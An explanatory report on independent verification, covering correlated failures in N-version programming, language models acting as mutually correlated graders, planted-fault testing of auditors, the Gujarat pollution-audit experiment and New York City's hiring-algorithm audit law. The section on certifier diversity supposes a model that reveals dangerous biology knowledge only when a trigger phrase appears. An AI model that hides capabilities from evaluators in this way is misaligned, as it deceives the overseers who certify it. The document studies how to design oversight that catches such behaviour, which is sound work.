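Voting still helped. The average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on about 4 in 100,000. But if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on only about 1 in a million.

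### The dispute

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students. After nearly five years of criticism, Knight and Leveson wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections and answers them one by one.

The critics' first objection was that their own experiments had come out differently. In a UCLA study of six programs, they found that identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the study hadn't tested independence, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and these shared failures are what matter to a voting system. Auditors can likewise miss the same dangerous capability for different reasons. One might ask questions that are too easy, and another might misread good answers.

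The critics' second objection was that the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment, and that students had already done their own testing. The students' programs also failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. Knight and Leveson argued that both sides had studied small programs. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, partly because UCLA's told programmers which algorithms to use, which would have made the programs more alike.

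A stronger complaint is that students writing a few hundred lines of code differ from professionals building an aircraft. Knight and Leveson had warned that their result might not extend to other programs. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities mostly settles the matter. Its team included John Kelly, one of the critics, and according to Knight and Leveson it reached the same conclusion they had.

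### Why hard faults defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who work separately can write programs that fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the same mathematics applies to checkers and the faults they miss.

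Let t be the probability that a checker of some kind misses a particular fault. It is small for easy faults and large for hard ones. Suppose that two checkers of this kind work separately, so that for any given fault their misses are independent. They then both miss that fault with probability t². Averaged over all faults, the chance that both miss is

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t),

where E means the average and Var(t) is the variance, a measure of how much t differs between faults. The naive multiplication gives only (E[t])². It is therefore too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find, in which case the variance is zero.

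For example, suppose 80% of faults are easy, and a checker misses each with probability 0.05. The other 20% are hard, and the checker misses each with probability 0.8.

- One checker misses 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20, or 20% of faults.
- Two checkers both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13, or 13%.
- Independence would have predicted 4%, and the difference of 9 percentage points is the variance of t.

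The first checker's miss is evidence that the fault is hard. The second checker misses only 20% of faults overall, but he misses 65% of the faults that the first checker missed (0.13 / 0.20), even though both are honest and neither copied the other's work.

The effect can be much larger when the required reliability is very high. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with a made-up but plausible spread of difficulty across inputs. A majority vote that fails less than once in a billion inputs would need five programs if they failed independently, but 17 under their model.

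They also found that extra programs can make a majority vote worse. If 60% of programmers would get some input wrong, a majority vote among a large group of their programs will almost certainly get it wrong too. A regulator can avoid this by investigating whenever even one verifier reports a fault. This rule produces more false alarms, but adding a verifier never causes more missed faults.

AI checkers can be an extreme case. If a checking program always gives the same verdict on the same fault, t is either 0 or 1 for each fault, so t² = t and running a second copy adds nothing. Coverage sets describe this case, in which each verifier either can or cannot settle a claim.

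### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different things difficult. For checkers, let t_A and t_B be the probabilities that methods A and B miss a particular fault. The chance that both miss a random fault is now

E[t_A t_B] = E[t_A] E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

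The last term, the covariance, is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if B tends to be good at finding what A misses. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods can do better together than if they failed independently.

In the example, suppose the second checker is as good as the first but finds a different 20% of faults hard. Each group of hard faults contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.008 to the joint miss rate. The remaining 60% of faults, which both find easy, contribute 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015. The two checkers together miss 1.75% of faults, compared with 13% for two checkers of the same kind. It would take 11 checkers of the first kind to do better.

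This requires the second method to do well on the cases where the first does badly. Littlewood and colleagues concede that this is unlikely when teams write different versions of a program, but they are more hopeful about checking, and they had some data on it.

In a laboratory simulation of railway signalling work, students looked for eight faults that researchers had planted in each of two programs. The faults came from real signalling projects. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested what the programs did. Readers missed 43% of the faults and testers 48%, but they struggled with different ones. For example, 94% of testers missed a fault that only 15% of readers missed. Littlewood and colleagues put these miss rates into the model to estimate how various pairs would do:

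| Pair | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% |
| One reader and one tester, if independent | 20.6% |

The mixed pair does best, even slightly better than independence would predict. But these figures were calculated from individual results, and no pairs were observed at work. The advantage over independence came from only one of the two programs, and there were only 16 faults in total, so it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere. The advantage over two people using the same method appeared in both programs and is more believable.

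### Language models as checkers

Developers and auditors increasingly use language models to grade other models, because people cannot read millions of answers. A regulator might therefore hope to get several independent opinions cheaply by asking models from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. The researchers measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong, which was 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Two models that picked at random from three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

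Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate similarity from accuracy. Two excellent models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, which the following example leaves out. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. With unrelated errors, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 0 means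 no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a stronger model trained under a weaker one's supervision gained more when the two knew different things.

Some of the shared error may be harmless. If the answer key for a question is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer, and such questions make up a larger share of the errors of more accurate models. A regulator also needs to know how often both checkers miss a dangerous fault, and the two papers' measures of agreement on exam questions are only indirect evidence about that.

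Models have improved a great deal since these papers, and replications on 2026 models are hard to find. If models' mistakes have kept becoming more alike, today's leading models are worse as independent checkers of each other than their predecessors were, but that is a guess. Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of one program, now that language models can do it cheaply. Anyone who does this with a single model should expect the versions to share many of the same mistakes, which is the problem Knight and Leveson found.

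### What would make certifiers different

*Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this field, distinguishes between leaving teams alone in the hope that they will make different mistakes and deliberately giving them different tools or constraints. The 27 programs show the risk of the first approach. For certifiers of AI systems, the second approach means looking for anything that would make the same faults hard for all of them to detect.

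Checkers that use the same methods can make the same mistakes. Suppose a model reveals its knowledge of dangerous biology only when a question contains a certain phrase. Ten laboratories that ask it ordinary questions will probably all miss this, but one that fine-tunes the model or studies its internals might find it. A laboratory with only black-box access can do neither, so restricting access also restricts how much the laboratories' methods can differ.

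Certifiers can also rely on the same data. If they all use the same public test questions, they will all miss whatever those questions leave out, and if they all use the developer's incident log, none of them will see an incident that has been deleted from it.

AI checkers may also make the same mistakes because they share a base model or training data. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale covers whether an auditor shares technical components with the auditee, but a regulator should also ask whether the auditors share them with one another. Two companies may sell auditing tools that run on the same underlying model, and even tools built on different models may have been trained on much the same text. Similarly, a panel of virologists who all trained in the same few laboratories may share blind spots, so it may be worth including someone who has run a hospital or a police investigation.

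Incentives also belong on the list, because in practice t includes the chance that a verifier finds a fault and doesn't report it. If every auditor would lose a client by reporting an expensive problem, they will tend to leave the same expensive problems unreported.

Some of this conflicts with standardisation. A detailed audit standard makes results comparable and stops lazy auditors from skipping steps, but it also leads every auditor to look in the same places, much as UCLA's long specification pushed its programmers towards the same design. A sensible compromise might be a common minimum set of tests, with part of each auditor's budget reserved for methods the others don't use.

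### Measuring the difference with planted faults

An overseer can't tell whether verifiers make separate mistakes by counting how often they agree, because they also agree when they have all missed the same thing. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments for treating agreement between programs as proof that the programs were right. The overseer needs to test the verifiers on faults it already knows about.

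The overseer could adapt the railway experiment to AI. It would collect faults like those found in real systems, such as a hidden capability, a safety filter that fails in one language or an altered access log. It would plant them in test models and records, then have several verifiers of each type look for them without knowing where they are. The fraction of each type that misses a given fault estimates t for that type. Averaging the squares of these fractions across faults gives the joint miss rate for two verifiers of the same type, and averaging the products of the two types' fractions gives it for a mixed pair. If the regulator cares only about two firms, it can give both the same faults and count how many both miss.

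Littlewood and colleagues also note that finding many faults is different from finding the ones that matter. Their software model weights each fault by how often it causes a failure. An AI regulator would presumably want to weight faults by the harm they could do, so that a verifier doesn't score well by finding many trivial ones, such as spelling mistakes in the documentation.

The number of planted faults limits what the overseer can conclude. To be 99% confident that fewer than 5% of faults of the planted kind get past both checkers, it would need to test the pair on 90 planted faults and find none that both missed. To be as confident that fewer than one in 1,000 get past both, it would need about 4,600, the same number of failure-free trials that *Modelling software design diversity* gives for a reactor protection system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification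 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates required of such systems. With planted faults, a regulator could realistically catch two auditors whose blind spots overlap badly, but it could not prove that both will miss a disaster only once in a million times.

Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. An overseer can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and a verifier may do well by learning what planted faults look like. Adding faults from real incidents as they come to light and retiring old ones would help.

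### When a similar checker is the better choice

Littlewood and colleagues measure the diversity of two methods by the squared distance between them, E[(t_A − t_B)²]. They prove that the pair with the greatest distance misses the fewest faults, provided that all the methods are equally effective when a regulator uses each of them twice. If they are not, the verifier with the highest diversity score may not be the best one to hire.

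Without that condition, the measure can mislead badly. Suppose the regulator has the first checker from the earlier example, who misses 20% of faults, and can add one of three others. One is of the same kind. Another is equally good but finds different faults hard. The third is weak and misses 95% of the faults the first checker finds easy, but only 70% of those the first finds hard.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Squared distance from the first | Both miss |
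|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | 20% | 0 | 13% |
| Equally good, different hard faults | 20% | 0.225 | 1.75% |
| Weak and different | 90% | 0.65 | 15% |

The weak checker is by far the most "diverse", and has the right sort of diversity, since he does relatively well on the faults that defeat the first checker. But he adds less than another checker of the same kind as the first, because he misses 70% of the hard faults, which is only slightly better than the other's 80%, and is very poor at finding the other faults.

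Littlewood and colleagues' own example is weaker than it looks. They imagine a new signalling program with more of the faults that testers are good at finding, and estimate that two testers would both miss 19.2% of its faults, while a tester and a code reader would both miss 19.4%. But this estimate uses average miss rates for two broad classes of fault. Ignoring the variation within each class, as they explain elsewhere in the paper, makes repeating a method look better than it is. Including the variation from their own data raises the figure for two testers to about 23%, which is higher than the figure for the mixed pair.

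Although the example is invented, it shows that difference alone is a poor reason to choose a second verifier. A regulator should look at how many of the first verifier's missed faults the candidate can find. In the table, the checker of the same kind finds 35% of them, the weak one 25%, and the equally good but different one 91%.

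## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays auditors

An auditor who finds a fault may leave it out of the report. One reason is that the audited company is the customer and can hire somebody else next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised experiment on this problem with factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

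### Plants that hired their own auditors

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

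The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed false readings. These safeguards had little effect. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and reviewed them only as a formality. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them, and lost.

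### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result. It could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
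2. **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from money the researchers had raised. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
3. **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges went back to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck" but not where it would happen. The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking.
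4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the researchers scored auditors by how far their readings differed from the colleges' readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants had not been warned that anyone might check their work. This let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution in both groups. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at the plants.

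### Honest reports and cleaner plants

The results for airborne dust show most clearly what auditors had been doing. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and under the old rules auditors reported that 93% of plants met it. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors' favourite readings were those just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| Rules | Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
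|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

An auditor who invents a reading presumably wants it to pass without looking too good. The new rules made such readings much less common but did not eliminate them.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges found it. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

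In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the change in reporting was not simply due to better auditors moving to the better-paid work. Comparing these firms' readings with the colleges' also suggests this, but the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

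Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the experimenters' own research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also very high.

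The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest auditing affected these plants most because they were the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

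### Which change did the work

The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not how much each contributed, because no group of plants received only one change and the sample was too small to split further.

The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules declined during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. No such jump occurred under the old rules. But auditors had also just seen their first-year scores, and the researchers had drawn new assignments, so the bonus was not the only change.

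Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while average pay rose by only 21,000. Without backchecks, a dishonest auditor could have kept the extra money. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

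The other changes also seem to depend on each other. Backchecks would be a weak incentive if plants could still reward lenient auditors with repeat business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the samples. This reasoning is plausible, but it is economic theory, not a result of the experiment.

### What Gujarat kept

In 2015, the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random, so that neither its officials nor the auditors can influence the choice. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed fee for the audit. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, also identifies random allocation and a predetermined fee as the recommendations the regulator followed. J-PAL's description of the new system does not mention backchecks or accuracy bonuses.

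The blog post *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017) had predicted trouble with the backchecks, arguing that auditing the auditors takes more effort than a weak state can sustain and that committed research staff had made the experiment's version unusually effective. It suggests that a test of a single layer of audits would have been preferable. It also doubts that the regulator was unaware of the false reports. The court was satisfied as long as reports arrived, industry liked the arrangement, and reform would have raised the awkward question of who would pay.

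The post's claim that everyone already knew third-party audits reduce pollution is less convincing, because Gujarat had third-party audits for 13 years before the experiment and many of their readings were made up. But its point about effort is good. If Gujarat kept the lottery and the fixed fee without the backchecks, it is running a system the experiment never tested. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

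Replications of the full package of reforms are hard to find, but Raji and colleagues collect related evidence from other industries. For example, car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that failed their car.

The same research team also tested whether the regulator could achieve more by inspecting plants more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to 10 times a year. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random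 ones.

This is consistent with the earlier experiment. Assigning auditors at random stops a plant from choosing a friendly one, but inspecting plants at random wastes visits on clean ones, at least when the regulator has some idea which plants are dirty.

### Measuring an AI model twice

A backcheck works for dust because two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. AI auditors usually have neither advantage. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators use different threat models, scoring rules and test procedures, and often don't state what counts as a pass. If two teams disagree about how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, an overseer may be unable to tell whether one was dishonest or both made reasonable choices. Paying auditors to match the second team could even do harm, because each team would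 have a reason to report what it expected the other to report and to avoid the unusual methods that make a second verifier useful.

The model may also change between the two tests. Developers have updated models in the middle of evaluations, and evaluators have only a limited ability to detect such changes. A fair backcheck would need a stored copy of the version the first team tested.

Some of the method carries over to AI. The crudest failure in Gujarat was that auditors were not taking the measurements. An overseer can check for this even without an agreed standard of safety. It could demand full records of an AI auditor's tests and rerun a random sample of them on the stored copy.

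Planted faults could replace backchecks for claims that are harder to check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an overseer secretly changes something and pays the agent according to whether he reports it. In Gujarat, the colleges could visit a plant without warning. But planting a fault in a developer's own system would normally need the developer's help, and a developer friendly with its auditor could pass on a hint, so planted faults test an auditor's skill better than his honesty.

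Random assignment would also have problems in AI, because evaluators specialise. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI from outside, and their organisations cover different risks. Apollo Research, for example, mainly studies deception by AI systems, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. If a lottery assigned Apollo to judge a virology claim, the audit would be independent but not very useful. A regulator could hold a separate draw for each type of claim, but some draws might have only two or three qualified organisations.

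AI auditors would also need time to understand a developer's systems, so randomly assigning auditors again every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of preparation, as in financial auditing. But familiarity can make auditors lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that found inspectors were easier on places they had inspected before.

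AI auditors depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need developers' goodwill to get access to future models, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. An evaluator embedded in a company has this problem even if someone else pays his salary. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. A pool of money for AI auditors would need a similar legal duty behind it, or developers could refuse to admit their assigned auditors.

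### Who else could pay

Philanthropists and the developers themselves pay for most outside assessment of AI today. Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to fund it in an appendix, but recommend only further research because there is little evidence about which would work. Most of the arguments below are therefore about incentives and have not been tested on AI.

Letting **the developer** choose and pay the auditor is the simplest arrangement. It needs no new law, and it charges the company that creates the risk. A good reputation can also be worth money to an auditor, and Duflo and colleagues found some sign of this even in Gujarat. But an auditor who competes for a developer's contracts has a reason to please the developer, and may do so without noticing. Brundage and colleagues fear the kind of "rubber stamping" they associate with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

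If **philanthropists** fund an auditor, it doesn't need the developer as a client. However, donors can lose interest or have their own views about what an audit should find, and a grant doesn't give the auditor a right to any access.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a motive to want the truth, while a developer may not. But an insurer cares about the claims it might have to pay, and these exclude harms that nobody can sue over and losses above the policy's limit. The worst AI disasters could be in both groups. Some insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover those risks has no reason to buy an audit.

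A pool of auditors run by a regulator is the closest option to the Gujarat experiment, and it cuts the link between an auditor's verdict and income. It depends on a regulator that wants accurate reports and has the staff to manage them. The Gujarat board had tolerated bad reports for years, and it did not have to fund the audits in the experiment.

A business customer, such as a hospital that relies on an AI system, would suffer from the system's failures, so it should want a candid audit. But each customer would prefer another to pay for it. Customers also have little reason to fund checks on whether thieves could steal a developer's model weights, or on how the developer's staff use unreleased models.

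If every developer paid a levy into a shared fund, no single one could punish an auditor by withholding a fee. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for much more auditing. If an industry body ran the fund, the few large developers could control it and still be the auditors' client in practice. An independent administrator would make the levy much like the regulator's pool.

These models can be combined, and who controls the money may matter more than where it comes from. Under Gujarat's current rules, plants again pay for their audits but can't choose the auditor. A levy on AI developers could work the same way if an independent body chose the auditors and set their fees in advance. It would also be sensible to reserve part of the levy for repeat checks from the start, since those look easiest to drop later.

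## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The law lets them choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat did before the experiment.

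The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers have to post the results, so outsiders have been able to count the audits and check some of them.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main job is to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

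The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool puts forward. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's rules include an invented example of a tool that screens résumés. These are three of its 14 combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
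| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

American employment lawyers often use the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Native American women fall just below 0.8 here, but if the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90.

Because ratios for small groups are unstable, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give that group's numbers and explain the omission. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this exception removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups.

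For tools that only score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can miss large differences among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

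### What the audit leaves out

The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Federal law also prohibits discrimination on other grounds, including religion, disability and being 40 or older, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still get excellent impact ratios. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool finds good workers, so a tool that picked applicants by lottery could do just as well.

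The law also leaves out many systems. It applies to screening for jobs and promotions, so it doesn't cover software that recommends whom to fire. The rules define a candidate as someone who has already applied, which excludes algorithms that decide who sees a job advertisement.

The law also sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

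Most employers that use hiring algorithms lease them from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the model. The auditor instead relies on records of past applicants that the employer or vendor supplies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that an audit may leave out some of these records, such as those from a particular period, as long as the summary discloses this.

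The rules include some requirements for independence. An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, he also must not work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. But if he never worked on the tool, he could leave the vendor's staff the week before the audit, and he can hope for repeat business from whoever hired him. The rules also don't require accreditation. In Raji and colleagues' comparison, every scheme in which the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor did require it. The auditor is therefore organisationally separate from the auditee but depends on it for money and information.

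### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

For example, if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and references 30% each, the law applies. If a second employer uses the same tool but gives the score 30%, interviews 40% and references 30%, the law doesn't apply as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule the other factors, even though the tool may be just as biased.

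Outsiders can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. Wright and colleagues would instead define the law's scope by a system's purpose. Any tool that scores or ranks applicants would then need an audit, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. These results may overstate how often employers post audits, since the researchers drew the sample partly from companies whose audits they had already found in a pilot study.

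The missing audits don't prove that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the law. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it keeps private or has posted where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are violating the law.

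The employers' answers didn't settle the matter. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That may be a real effect of the law, but it wouldn't show up in a count of audits. Gujarat had less of this problem because the court had ordered polluting plants to file a report every year, so the regulator could at least tell when a report was missing.

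In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. The tools may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but their data are what one would expect if employers were doing so.

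Employers have a motive to withhold low ratios. The fine for a continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A low ratio on the company's own website would help the person suing. This risk may have grown in December 2025, when New York State wrote into its Human Rights Law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them.

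If half of all hiring tools failed the four-fifths rule and none of their users published the audits, every published audit would show a tool that passed. The published record could then be as misleading as Gujarat's invented readings, even if every auditor calculated the results honestly.

### A second look at 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

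The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

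Some of the 17 might not survive a full investigation. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt write for a firm that sells bias audits, so both have some reason to make enforcement sound imminent. But a few borderline judgements probably don't explain a gap this large, and the Comptroller found a more ordinary explanation in how the department worked. It didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews, and it rarely used its arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

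The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the problems were found among employers that had at least tried to comply. Neither review of these companies could reveal anything about employers that had published no audits, which was the largest gap in both. The Comptroller's auditors also sensibly searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that might be using these tools.

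The department mostly waited for complaints, and few came, partly because callers had trouble making them. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer he was accusing. Job applicants would also struggle to know they had grounds to complain, since an employer that breaks the law may never mention the tool.

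The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. The first point is weak because most test calls failed to reach the department, so it would not have collected much evidence. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, more technical help and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

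The Comptroller's review worked much like a Gujarat backcheck, and checking only 32 companies was enough to show that the department was probably missing many violations. However, nobody's pay depended on the result, and the department could reject any of the recommendations.

The department has since gained money and expertise. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and that in September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department also issued a policy statement warning companies against using algorithms in ways that harm consumers or workers. These changes could help the department oversee hiring tools, but Levine is also working on hidden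 fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay.

In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the New York City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. A proposed POWER Act would let workers and nonprofits sue over unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If the act covers hiring tools, applicants would no longer have to rely on the department to enforce the law. The basic duties under Local Law 144 are unchanged.

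### The case for a narrow audit

The best defence of the law is that auditors can do what it requires. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to automate the tests. They think the framework has limits, including in the groups and metrics it covers. But nobody could automate an audit of whether a hiring tool is "fair" without first defining the word. Two auditors with the same records should also get the same impact ratio, so an overseer can tell when one has made a mistake.

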